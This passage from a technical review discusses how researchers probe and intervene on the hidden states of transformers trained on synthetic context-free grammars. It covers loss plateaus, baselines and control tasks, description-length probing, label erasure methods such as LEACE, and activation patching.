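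As a better control, Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained further models on filtered strings and probed their last layer with unfiltered ones. Probes could recover the ancestors of blocks of four tokens, but not the symbols above them, from the model trained on data filtered at level 3, and only the parents of pairs from the model trained on data filtered at level 4. All of these models had the same design and received the same kind of test string, in which every ancestor is recoverable in principle. The upper symbols could be decoded only where the training data had made them useful for prediction.

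A transformer that Garnier-Brun and colleagues constructed by hand also processes one level of the tree per layer. Belief propagation normally goes up the tree and then back down, which would take eight steps here. Their version does both at once in four layers. It starts the downward calculation before it has reached the top, and stores a separate result for each value the ancestor might have. This takes 28 numbers per token, while the trained models had 128.

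The trained models don't need to process one level of the tree per layer, even though the agreement between the construction and the probes suggests this schedule. When the task was to name the root, three-layer models needed only slightly more data than four-layer models, and only a one-layer model did clearly worse. A three-layer model can't process four levels at one level per layer. The probes probably match the construction so closely because Garnier-Brun and colleagues gave the network one layer for each of the four levels.

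### Loss plateaus and the symbols behind them

In his comparison of fixed and varying trees, Parley also used probes to track the hidden symbols across layers and over training. His grammar is one of the random layered grammars he had studied with Cagnetta and Wyart, with three levels of rules and eight symbols at each level. Each nonterminal has two rules that produce pairs and sixteen that produce triples, all picked at random, and pairs and triples are equally likely overall. The strings have 8 to 27 tokens, and there are 1,872 possible tree shapes.

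Parley's models for varying trees have six or twelve layers and predict only the last token of a string. He tested them on strings in which every branching is three-way, the hardest case because there are far more three-symbol rules to learn. This tree shape makes up one training string in 8,192, or about 33,000 examples by the last checkpoint he probed, so he exaggerates slightly in calling it practically unseen in training. But those examples cover a minute fraction of the roughly 10^16 strings with this shape.

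The loss falls in steps during training, with a long plateau between drops. Parley could calculate the height of each plateau from the grammar by working out how well an ideal reader would do with a given amount of knowledge.

The first plateau comes from an ambiguity in the last three tokens. Suppose that the string ends in a, b and an unknown token. The three may be a single constituent. Alternatively, b and the unknown token may be a pair, and a may belong to the constituent before. The grammar uses a quarter of all possible pairs and triples, so on average two of the eight tokens complete a valid triple and two complete a valid pair. A model that can't distinguish the two cases has to spread its prediction over both sets. With *v* symbols per level and a fraction *f* of combinations in use, its loss on the three-way strings is approximately

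ln(*vf*) + (1 − *f*) ln 2,

where the last term is the cost of the confusion. For this grammar the total is 1.21, which corresponds to choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens. Without the confusion the loss would be ln 2, or a choice between two.

To resolve the confusion, the model needs information from further back. If the three tokens before the final constituent also form a valid triple, the last three tokens almost certainly belong together, because two valid triples in a row rarely occur by accident. The model can use this evidence once it recognises the constituent over tokens 22 to 24. To improve further, it has to use the rules one level up. The symbols over tokens 19 to 21 and 22 to 24 jointly limit which symbol can cover the last three tokens, which narrows down the last token. Finally, the level-2 symbols over the first 18 tokens limit which level-2 symbol can cover the last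 nine.

Parley probed three of the thirteen hidden symbols in such a tree, all of them necessary by this reasoning. For each layer and checkpoint, he fitted a separate linear probe on 32,768 hidden states, taken at the last token of each constituent. The table's third column expresses the loss as a number of equally likely tokens. The last two values in that column are rough figures from Parley's recursive formula.

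| Steps | What the ideal reader knows | Choices for the last token | Newly decodable symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | Last three tokens, grouping unknown | 3.4 | None of the three |
| 16,384 | Last three tokens, grouping known | 2 | Level 3, tokens 22–24 |
| 262,144 | Rules for the lowest two levels | about 1.5 | Level 3, tokens 19–21 |
| 2,097,152 | All the rules | about 1.3 | Level 2, tokens 1–9 |

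Each symbol became decodable at the stage where the calculation requires it.

### How much the timing adds

Early checkpoints serve as a baseline for later ones. High probe accuracy on a finished model could arise because the label is easy to extract from almost any mixture of the tokens. That wouldn't explain why a symbol can't be decoded at 1,024 steps but can be at 16,384, since the probe and the strings are the same at both checkpoints and only the model has changed.

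The two level-3 symbols are the most informative part of the result. The one over tokens 22 to 24 appears a stage before the other, and it is also the one that helps prediction first. Constituent size can't easily explain this difference, because each symbol covers three tokens. The same rules also connect both symbols to their tokens, so they should appear together if they became decodable as soon as the model had learned the rules. The level-2 symbol is less informative because it is both higher in the tree and further from the predicted token, so almost any theory would lead us to expect it last.

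The training task also strengthens the case. In ordinary next-token training, the hidden state at token 9 is used to predict token 10, so a symbol found there might be a by-product of that prediction. Parley's models make only one prediction, at the end of the string, so training rewards storing a symbol at token 9 only if later positions can use it through attention.

Even so, this evidence is only correlational. A model could form a symbol but base its prediction on something else it learned over the same period. The checkpoints are also far apart, each at 8 to 16 times as many steps as the one before. Between steps 16,384 and 262,144, the loss fell to the third plateau and the symbol over tokens 19 to 21 became decodable, but four checkpoints can't show which happened first. If the symbol formed after the loss fell, it couldn't have caused the improvement. Closer checkpoints around each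 drop would show the order with little extra work.

The probes also had an easier task than the model, because Parley fitted and tested them only on three-way strings, where constituents always end at the same positions. A probe at token 24 was therefore never trained or tested on a string in which a constituent ends at token 23 instead, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model can tell these cases apart.

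Finally, the results come from one random grammar and one task. Parley argues that a single grammar is representative because quantities such as the best possible loss hardly vary from one random grammar to the next. That justifies the calculated plateaus. Experiments would be needed to show whether the internal representations are equally stable across grammars, and whether the stages would line up as neatly if the model had to predict every token.

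The staged order may not hold for every grammar. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict the last of four tokens under a fixed tree with two levels of rules, and varied how many rules each symbol effectively uses. With many rules per symbol, the models first learned to predict the token from its immediate neighbour, and learned to use the other two tokens only after a plateau about a thousand times as long. With only a handful of rules per symbol, the plateau disappeared and the models learned both levels in a single step. The study measured the loss, not the hidden states. But if symbols become decodable as the loss falls, as they do in Parley's experiment, then all the symbols in a grammar with few rules per symbol should become decodable at about the same time, and their order of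 appearance would provide no evidence either way.

### Why the top of the tree sits in the middle of the network

In Parley's fully trained six-layer and twelve-layer models, probe accuracy for the level-2 symbol over tokens 1 to 9 rises through the first half of the network and levels off at the middle layer.

To find out what the second half of the layers does, Parley fitted another linear probe at the final position to predict the missing token itself. The probe's loss at a given layer indicates how well the model would predict the token without the later layers. Early in training, when the model relies on the last three tokens, this loss reaches its final value after a few layers. In the fully trained model, it keeps falling through the second half of the layers. The model needs more layers to reach its best prediction in the last stage of training than in the stage before.

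He interprets this as the two passes of the inside-outside algorithm. When tree shapes vary, working upwards from the tokens produces false constituents. A parser can reject these only after finding that they don't fit into a complete tree, so information has to travel back down from the most abstract symbols to the tokens. The most abstract symbols would then be computed halfway through the layers, and the remaining layers would use them to refine the prediction.

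Models trained on a single tree shape behave differently. In a three-layer transformer trained only on three-way trees, the last-token probe reaches the best loss for the first stage after one layer, for the second stage after two and for the third after three. This resembles the one-level-per-layer pattern of Garnier-Brun and colleagues, but they probed for the hidden symbols, while Parley's result here concerns only the predicted token. When the shape is known, there are no false constituents to reject, so each layer can apply one level of rules and improve the prediction immediately.

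The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the models also differed in depth. Parley used three layers for the fixed tree and six or twelve for the varying trees, where three weren't enough. A six-layer model trained on the fixed tree might also spread its work over more layers and finish later. Training one would show how much of the difference is due to the trees.

The layer at which a symbol is ready seems to depend on the network's depth. Parley used a grammar with the same three levels of rules for both models, but the level-2 symbol is ready at about layer 3 in the shallower model and layer 6 in the twelve-layer one, roughly halfway through each. The twelve-layer model was also half as wide, which may have delayed the symbol. If each step of the algorithm took a fixed number of layers, the symbol would be ready at the same layer in both models, so a layer number can't be read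 as a count of parsing steps.

The last-token probe is also only indirect evidence for a downward pass. It shows that the prediction improves in the later layers, but this would happen in any network that refines its answer gradually. A probe for outside probabilities at intermediate levels of the tree would test Parley's interpretation more directly. If he is right, these probabilities should become decodable in the second half of the network, from near the root down to the tokens, the reverse of the order for the symbols.

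## Controls and baselines: what an accuracy is worth

The accuracies reported so far are hard to judge on their own because the string determines most of the labels. Someone who knows the rules of cfg3f could parse a string and identify nearly every ancestor without looking at a hidden state. A sufficiently powerful classifier could recover the same labels from hidden states that encoded only the tokens.

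### The raw-token objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this worry precise. They measure what the hidden states *R* reveal about a label *T* by their mutual information,

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*),

where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of the hidden states. A transformer computes its hidden states from the string, so they can't reveal more about the label than the string does. If no two strings produce the same hidden states, they can't reveal less either, because an ideal reader could work out the string from them. In the toy grammar, the first token's level-2 ancestor is equally likely to be A or B, which is one bit of uncertainty, and the whole string still leaves 0.25 bits on average. The mutual information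 is therefore 0.75 bits, whether the reader has the raw tokens, the hidden states of a trained transformer or those of an untrained one.

The assumption that the hidden states are distinct is mild, since two vectors of real numbers are almost never exactly equal. In theory, a perfect predictor of the toy language could have identical final states after aa and abb. In a real network the two states would differ slightly, and an ideal probe could amplify the difference.

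Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, because a weaker one only underestimates the information. They accept that we would learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. Their experiments show that real probes fall far short of this ideal. They estimated how much more information about parts of speech multilingual BERT provides than word vectors without context, and found a gain in only five of eleven languages. In the others, the estimate was zero or negative. A negative gain is impossible in theory, since BERT's states also determine the word. The negative estimates arose because even the best of 50 neural networks, fitted on limited data, could not extract all the information.

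If every network contains the same information, training can still change how easily a probe extracts it. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that probing results can be read this way, and ask for a rigorous measure of how easy extraction is.

### Restricting the probe, or measuring its effort

The usual reply is to restrict the probe to a linear function. A better reason for this than simplicity is that the parts of a transformer layer start by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix, so the next layer can directly use any label that a linear probe can extract. This argument is weaker for the last layer, where Allen-Zhu and Li took their main measurements, because only the matrix that produces the next-token scores comes after it. It applies better to the probes they fitted to earlier layers.

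Making a probe linear also doesn't limit its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li fitted theirs on 1.8 million samples, or up to about 920 million tokens. With that many examples, a probe might reach high accuracy even on labels that are quite hard to extract.

The alternative is to measure the effort directly. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has the hidden states and the labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The measure is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. In the "online" version, this works as follows:

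1. The sender transmits the first small block of labels without using a probe, at a cost of log₂ *K* bits each for *K* possible labels.
2. Both sides fit the same probe to the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next, larger block. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits.
4. They repeat the last two steps until the receiver has all the labels.

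The total is small only if the probe becomes accurate after few examples. A second version adds the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the number needed for the labels, and Voita and Titov found that the two versions agree.

They tested the measure on ELMo, a recurrent language model, with a large neural network as the probe. One set of labels was the real parts of speech, and the other gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag. On ELMo's first layer, the probe was 97.5 percent accurate on the real tags and 91.9 percent on the random ones, but the real tags took 96 kilobits to transmit and the random ones took 515. On the input vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 against 93.7 percent), but they still took more kilobits to transmit (302 against 173).

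This measure takes little extra work to compute for synthetic grammars. Allen-Zhu and Li fitted their probe on new strings at every step, so the probe's loss on each batch, before it learns from that batch, is the code length of the batch's labels. Adding up these losses over the 30,000 steps would give an online description length. Comparing the totals for a trained and an untrained network would show how much easier the labels are to extract after training, even where the final accuracies are close.

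### Majority answers and rare labels

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common label. In the grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li print, which has the same number of rules as cfg3f, the start symbol 1 (they call it "root") can become 20 21, 20 20, 20 19 21 or 21 19 19, with equal probability. Four of these ten symbols are 20, so always predicting 20 is right for 40 percent of tokens if the constituents are equally long on average. For ancestors, a slightly better baseline also takes position into account.

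A reader who also knows which constituent a token belongs to, but recognises nothing inside it, does much better, getting 70 percent of tokens right. The first of two constituents is always a 20, and the second of three is always a 19. Each of the other three places has two equally likely symbols, so the reader is right for seven of the ten symbols.

The probe on an untrained network scores 68.6 percent at this level, which looks high for a choice among three labels. The probe isn't given the locations of the constituents, but it can estimate a token's position from its distance to the markers at the start and end of the string, and this could account for most of the score. On cfg3h, the probe on an untrained network scores 92.8 percent at level 2, so the trained models' perfect score there is a gain of only about seven points.

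Boundaries near the root are a more extreme case. At level 2 of cfg3f, they are so rare that always answering "no" is right about 99 percent of the time. The untrained network reaches 99.4 percent and the relative-attention model 99.8 percent. Allen-Zhu and Li point out this imbalance and therefore scale their chart colours separately for each level.

The untrained network's extra 0.4 points probably come from the last token of each string, which is a boundary at every level. An end marker follows this token, so a probe can find the boundary by recognising the marker. In 100 strings of 247 tokens each, with an average of 2.5 level-2 boundaries per string, 100 of the 250 boundaries are at the end of a string. A probe that finds only those 100 makes 150 errors among 24,700 tokens, an accuracy of 99.4 percent.

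Precision and recall suit rare labels better than accuracy does. Recall is the share of true boundaries that the probe finds, and precision is the share of its predicted boundaries that are correct. The table converts the accuracies into recall and F1 by assuming that every error is a missed boundary. Allen-Zhu and Li round their accuracies to a tenth of a percentage point, so each model's error count could be off by about 12.

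| Level-2 boundaries in cfg3f | Accuracy | Errors in 100 strings | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 99.0% | 250 | 0% | 0% |
| "Yes" only at the end of the string | 99.4% | 150 | 40% | 57% |
| Untrained network | 99.4% | 148 | 41% | 58% |
| Standard GPT | 99.7% | 74 | 70% | 83% |
| Relative GPT | 99.8% | 49 | 80% | 89% |

A 0.4-point difference in accuracy becomes a difference of about 30 points in F1. If some of the errors are false alarms, the relative model's F1 hardly changes, but the untrained network's could be as high as 77 percent. Counts of misses and false alarms would give the actual F1 scores. Leaving out the last token of each string would also be sensible. The relative model's recall in the table then falls from 80 to 67 percent, because the 49 errors count against 150 boundaries.

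### What an untrained network rules out

An untrained transformer has the same architecture as a trained one and receives the same strings, so its hidden states also mix information from different positions. If a probe is much more accurate on the trained network, the probe and the architecture alone can't explain the higher accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li used a relative-attention model with random weights for this comparison.

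To compare levels with different baselines, it helps to ask what share of the baseline's errors has gone. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a measure of this kind,

error reduction = 1 − (probe's error ÷ control's error),

to compare real targets with shuffled ones. With the untrained network as the control, the results for ancestors in cfg3f are as follows.

| Level | Accuracy on the untrained network | Errors removed: relative GPT | Standard GPT | DeBERTa |
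|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 4 | 44.6% | 91% | 90% | 93% |
| 3 | 59.1% | 83% | 72% | 61% |
| 2 | 68.6% | 79% | 55% | 28% |

The relative model is slightly more accurate at level 2 than at level 3 (93.5 against 92.9 percent), but it removes a smaller share of the untrained network's errors at level 2. Comparison with that baseline also makes DeBERTa's weakness near the root much clearer, since its 77.5 percent accuracy at level 2 is only nine points higher.

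These percentages treat every remaining error as avoidable, which the posterior ceiling may not allow. Replacing 100 percent with the ceiling gives the share of the possible improvement,

(accuracy − baseline) ÷ (ceiling − baseline).

The accuracy ceiling for level 2 of cfg3f is between about 94.2 and 100 percent, so the relative model has achieved between 79 and 97 percent of the possible improvement.

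A small gain over an untrained network doesn't prove that training contributed little. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, fitted a linear probe for parts of speech to ELMo's second layer and to an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's input vectors. The probe was 96.6 percent accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent accurate on the untrained layer. But the word itself was much easier to identify from the untrained layer, and a word is a strong clue to its part of speech, so the probe probably relied on different information in the two cases.

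### Probes that see only nearby tokens

A probe that receives the raw tokens in a window around each position tests whether the label depends only on local patterns. For English words, such a probe has to generalise from limited data, but the cfg3 grammars have only three terminals, so there are 3¹¹ = 177,147 possible windows of eleven tokens. A researcher could generate enough strings to record the most common label for nearly every window that occurs. Apart from small sampling errors, no method that sees only those eleven tokens could predict the label more accurately.

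If a probe on a trained model beats this table, the model's hidden states must contain information from more distant tokens. The comparison would be most informative at levels 4 and 5, where constituents average about 16 and 6 tokens. At level 2, any window small enough for a table covers only a fraction of a constituent, so beating the table would be weak evidence that the model recognises the whole constituent.

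The closest thing to this in the grammar studies is a probe that Zhao and colleagues trained on the initial vectors of three adjacent words. It scored within 11 F1 points of the probe on their best layer, which suggests that an untrained network or a single word's initial vector may be too weak to serve as a study's only baseline.

### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word a random tag from the same set of 45 used for the real labels, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

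| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probes gain almost no accuracy on the real tags but a great deal on the random ones. A hidden layer of ten units is enough for the real task, so probes with hundreds of units have far more capacity than it needs. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize a probe at the time, didn't reliably help.

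Zhao and colleagues adapted the idea to their tree probe by giving each word a random value of −1, 0 or +1 in place of the real change in depth. On Treebank sentences, the linear probe's best selectivity was 20.6 points and the small network's was 16.2. The small network recovers trees slightly more accurately, but it is also better at learning arbitrary labels, so part of its advantage may come from what the probe itself learns rather than from the transformer's representations.

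Their figures also show a problem with selectivity. Between the first and ninth layers, the linear probe's selectivity rises from 8.3 to 20.6 points, but only 4.1 points of that increase come from better accuracy on the real target, which rises from 76.0 to 80.1 percent. The other 8.2 points come from lower accuracy on the random labels, which falls from 67.7 to 59.5 percent. Later layers make individual words harder to identify, which increases selectivity even if they don't encode the tree any better.

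This is a reason to doubt the usual interpretation of high selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes to indicate that a representation encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that random labels can't be in the representation, because a word's label depends only on which word it is, and the hidden states contain that information. Pimentel and colleagues add that the best possible solution to a random-label task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

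Hewitt and Liang's version of the control task would fail for the cfg3 grammars because they have only three terminals. The probe would have just three random assignments to learn, and it could learn them from any hidden state that encodes the current token. Its accuracy on random labels would be close to 100 percent for both trained and untrained networks. Zhao and colleagues could use the method because their grammar has an English vocabulary.

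The grammar studies differ a good deal in the comparisons they ran:

| Study | Comparisons for the probe results |
|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Untrained network |
| Zhao and colleagues | Trees that always branch to the right; initial vectors of one word and of three words; random labels; score of the exact algorithm |
| Garnier-Brun and colleagues | Models trained on strings without the upper levels of structure; a known ceiling of 100 percent |
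| Parley | Earlier checkpoints of the same model |

### Trained models with fixed attention

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained two models that are useful controls for claims about mechanism, although they built them for a different purpose. In both, the attention weights depend only on the distance between positions, so they are the same for every string. The first model learns these weights during training. The second uses weights fixed in advance, with each of its eight heads taking a plain average over a window of earlier tokens. The windows range from 1 to 255 tokens.

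The table compares them with the ordinary models on cfg3f. The second column is the divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the true ones, which is zero for a perfect predictor. The other columns are ancestor accuracies from the full-sequence probe.

| Model | Divergence | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT | 0.00455 | 97.6% | 94.3% | 88.4% | 85.9% |
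| Relative GPT | 0.00043 | 97.5% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| Learned fixed attention | 0.00093 | 97.9% | 95.6% | 93.5% | 93.9% |
| Plain averages | 0.00112 | 98.2% | 95.8% | 93.2% | 93.5% |

Both fixed-attention models match or beat the relative model at every level, so attention that responds to content isn't necessary for these accuracies. Because the differences are small and come from single training runs, they don't show that fixed attention encodes ancestors better. The boundary results are equally close, and all three models reach 99.8 percent at level 2.

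One claim is that GPT models parse by something like dynamic programming, using attention between the ends of constituents to fetch partial results. A fixed attention pattern can't do this, because constituents end at different places in different strings. But probes decode the ancestor and boundary labels just as accurately from models with fixed attention patterns. These accuracies are therefore no evidence that GPT models use attention this way, and any evidence has to come from the attention patterns themselves.

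A network with fixed attention can still parse. Its feed-forward layers respond to content, so each layer can collect tokens from fixed distances and then compute what they form. Convolutional networks, like those that Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart trained on similar grammars, work in much the same way. Fixed attention is also compatible with dynamic programming, since the heads in the hand-built inside-outside transformer also attend to positions a fixed distance away.

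Flexible attention improves the model's predictions but not the accuracy with which a linear probe recovers ancestors from its last layer. The relative model's divergence is less than half that of either fixed-attention model, and Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that attention based on position alone is not enough to learn these grammars fully. The relative model may be better at working out which symbols can come next.

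An untrained network lacks everything that training provides, so a trained network that beats it can't show which part of what it learned matters. A trained model that lacks only the proposed mechanism is a more specific control. Garnier-Brun and colleagues applied the same principle to the data by removing the upper levels of structure from the training strings.

### A control task for grammars

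A control task for a grammar with few terminals has to assign random labels to something other than tokens. Rules are a natural choice. The researcher keeps the strings, trees and boundaries as they are, but changes which rules count as belonging to the same symbol. The procedure for one level would be:

1. List all the rules that rewrite a symbol at that level.
2. Deal them out at random to new labels, giving each new label as many rules as one of the real symbols has.
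3. Label each token according to the rule that produced its constituent at that level.
4. Fit the same probe to the new labels, and repeat with other random assignments.

The toy grammar has four level-2 rules, which can form two pairs in three ways.

| First label | Second label | Ceiling for token 1 from the whole string |
|---|---|---|
| A → ab, A → abb | B → aa, B → ab | 87.5% (real grammar) |
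| A → ab, B → aa | A → abb, B → ab | 87.5% |
| A → ab, B → ab | A → abb, B → aa | 100% |

The third grouping has a higher ceiling because both parses of abab now give the first token the same label. The ceiling therefore has to be calculated for each random assignment, and scores should be compared relative to their ceilings. At level 6 of the printed grammar, one symbol has four rules and the other two have three each. That allows 2,100 groupings, enough to see whether the real one stands out.

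If the probe did better on the real grouping than on nearly all the others, the hidden states would be grouping phrases as the grammar does. Accuracy on the real grouping alone can't establish this. As the theory showed, a full-sequence linear probe could recover A and B at their ceiling even if the model represented the phrases ab, abb and aa as three separate symbols. But the probe could then also reach the ceiling for the other two groupings in the table, so the real one would have no advantage. If the model instead kept A and B but discarded the choice of rule, the probe would do well only on the real grouping.

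If the probe were no more accurate on the real grouping than on the others, the result would be harder to interpret. The model might not represent the grammar's symbols, or it might represent them and also encode which rule produced each phrase. Description length could help distinguish these cases, since a probe might learn the real grouping from fewer examples even if it ends up equally accurate on all of them.

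Position still partly predicts the shuffled rules, because some rules are more common in some places. A second control isolates this effect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, shuffled the real labels among hidden states at the same position. This preserves how often each label occurs there but breaks its connection with the content. For a grammar, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels among tokens at the same relative position in strings of similar length. A probe fitted to these labels could learn only how they vary with position, so its accuracy would test whether the untrained network's 68.6 percent comes mostly from position.

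Neither control would identify the parsing procedure, and both fixed-attention models might pass the controls. The controls also wouldn't show that the model uses the symbols to predict the next token. To test that, a researcher has to change the hidden states, for example by erasing a label from them, and see what happens to the output.

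## Interventions: whether models use what probes can read

A probe can find a label that has no effect on the model's predictions. In the models of Allen-Zhu and Li, for example, the last-layer state at the end of a large constituent encodes more than the next-token prediction can use. Earlier layers may have used the extra information, or it may never have been used. Even Parley's finding that symbols become decodable as the loss falls is a correlation, and doesn't show that the model uses those symbols to predict.

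*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes two results that would support the claim that a model uses the information a probe finds: the model does worse when an edit to its hidden states removes the information, and better when an edit corrects a mistake in it. Synthetic grammars allow a stricter standard because the researcher can calculate what the output should become after an edit. A label then counts as causally used only if the new output matches that calculation.

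### Erasing a label

The simplest edit deletes the direction that a linear probe reads. If *w* is the probe's list of weights for a two-valued label, scaled to length 1, the edited state is

*h′* = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*.

The probe now gives every token the same score, but the hidden state may still encode the label and may have lost other information. For example, suppose the hidden state is two numbers, (*y* + *n*, *n*), where *y* is +1 for A and −1 for B, and *n* is an unrelated feature that the model needs, also +1 or −1. A probe can recover *y* perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first.

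| *y* | *n* | Hidden state | After deleting the probe's direction | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | −1 | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |

After the deletion, a new probe that predicts A for values above 1 is still right in three of the four cases, and any later layer that reads *n* from the second number gets a distorted value. Both problems arise because the probe reads along (1, −1), while changing the label moves the state along (1, 0).

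Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the surviving label by repeating the deletion. It fits a probe, deletes its direction, fits another probe to what remains, and continues until no new probe does better than guessing. In the example, the second round deletes the only direction left, so every state becomes (0, 0). This removes *n* along with the label, so a drop in the model's accuracy could not be attributed to losing the label. Elazar and colleagues address this problem with two controls. They delete the same number of random directions, which should do less harm, and they give the model the true label back, which should restore its accuracy if the missing label caused the drop.

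LEACE, published by Nora Belrose and colleagues in 2023, avoids most of the damage. For a two-valued label it computes

*h′* = *h* − *c* · [*c*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − μ)] / [*c*ᵀΣ⁻¹*c*],

where μ is the mean hidden state, Σ is the covariance matrix of the states, and *c* is their covariance with the label. The expression in brackets measures the label along a probe's direction, and the formula then subtracts it along *c*, the direction in which the label moves the state. The last column of the table shows the result: *n* is intact and *y* has disappeared. Afterwards no linear probe can beat a constant guess, and no other linear edit with this guarantee changes the states less on average.

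LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes. If the states labeled A were (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and those labeled B were (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the two labels would have the same mean state. LEACE would then change nothing, although a feed-forward layer could still compute the label by multiplying the two numbers. LEACE also removes whatever else differs on average between the labels. Ancestor labels near the root of cfg3f depend strongly on position, so erasing one would remove some information about position. Erasing a shuffled label with the same relation to position would show how much of the effect comes from losing position information.

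If erasing a label does not hurt the model's performance, the model may have a copy elsewhere or recompute it in a later layer. Belrose and colleagues therefore also erase the label at every layer in turn. This makes a null result more convincing but gives the edits more chances to damage something else.

Overwriting a label is more informative than deleting it, because researchers can predict the direction in which the model's output should change. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this, AlterRep, in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. It changes how BERT encodes one feature while aiming to leave the rest of the state alone. When they altered the information about where relative clauses begin and end, BERT's word predictions changed in a way consistent with English grammar.

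The same approach could test whether corrections help. A researcher could pick tokens in cfg3f strings where the probe gives the wrong ancestor even though the earlier tokens determine the label, push the state towards the correct ancestor, and check whether the next-token loss falls.

### Swapping hidden states between strings

Another way to change a representation is to copy one from a different input. Researchers call this an interchange intervention or activation patching, and it takes three steps:

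1. Run the model on a source string and store its hidden states.
2. Run it on a base string, but replace the state at one layer and position with the stored one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and compare the output with the normal one.

Swaps are good at showing where a model stores information. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, used them on a recall task in which the model receives pairs such as A 2 C 3 F 9, then a key such as C, and must output 3. When they corrupted the key inside the list, the transformer's probability of the right answer fell from nearly 100 percent to about 5 percent. Restoring only the hidden state entering the second layer at the value (the 3) brought the probability back to nearly 100 percent, while restoring only the one at the final C had no clear effect. The first layer must therefore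 have stored the key alongside its value.

Mamba, a network that uses a running state instead of attention, reached 90 percent on the same task, but only the restoration at the final C worked. Arora and colleagues first took this to mean that Mamba retrieves the answer directly, without associating keys and values beforehand. Swaps inside the layer then showed that a small component that mixes neighbouring tokens does associate them. The earlier swaps could not locate this step because they replaced larger parts of the network.

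Arora and colleagues found the same mechanisms in a version of the task whose strings come from a probabilistic context-free grammar. However, they swapped the states of visible keys and values rather than codes for nonterminals.

Testing a label that spans many tokens requires a more selective edit than replacing a whole hidden state, because the state contains much more than that label. Copying the last-layer state at the final token, for example, always copies the source string's prediction too, whatever the model represents. Swaps between strings with the same label are also uninformative, since nothing should change. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which compared trained networks with a tree-shaped algorithm for logical inference between sentences, therefore focused on pairs where the swap should change the answer.

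### Learning which part to swap

Instead of copying the whole state, a researcher can copy its component in a chosen subspace. With base state *h*_b, source state *h*_s, and a matrix *R* whose rows are perpendicular directions of length 1, the edited state is

*h′* = *h*_b + *R*ᵀ*R*(*h*_s − *h*_b).

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the general intervention as translating the state into new variables with a reversible map, swapping one of them, and translating back. To find *R* by gradient descent, the researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be using, works out what the algorithm would output if one of its variables came from the source, and trains *R* so that the edited network gives the same output. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied this to the language model Alpaca and scored the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the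 network and the algorithm agree.

The search can find a direction *R* along which swapping changes the output, even if the model never uses the label in normal operation. Suppose that one number in the hidden state is +1 for A and −1 for B, but no later layer uses it. A second number would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every string. The state is then (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B, and swapping either number alone leaves the output unchanged. But if *R* is the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, copying the A state's component along *R* into the B state produces (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the output changes.

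Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda drew attention to this in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. They recommend splitting a learned direction into the part that later weights can read and the part they can't, then swapping only the readable part. In the example, the readable part is the second number, and swapping it has no effect, which reveals the illusion.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who had worked on the subspace method, replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations most people would accept. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their subspaces. The dispute is easier to avoid with a grammar than with English, because a researcher can learn *R* from one set of predictions and test it on others for which the grammar requires a different change. A direction that only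 raises or lowers one token's score should fail that test.

More flexible maps make the search less informative. With no limit on the map, a researcher could reconstruct the entire input from a hidden state, change the label, and construct the hidden state of a new input that fits the changed label. Almost any network would then appear to implement the algorithm. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) cites work by Sutter and colleagues for a similar warning about what a successful alignment can show.

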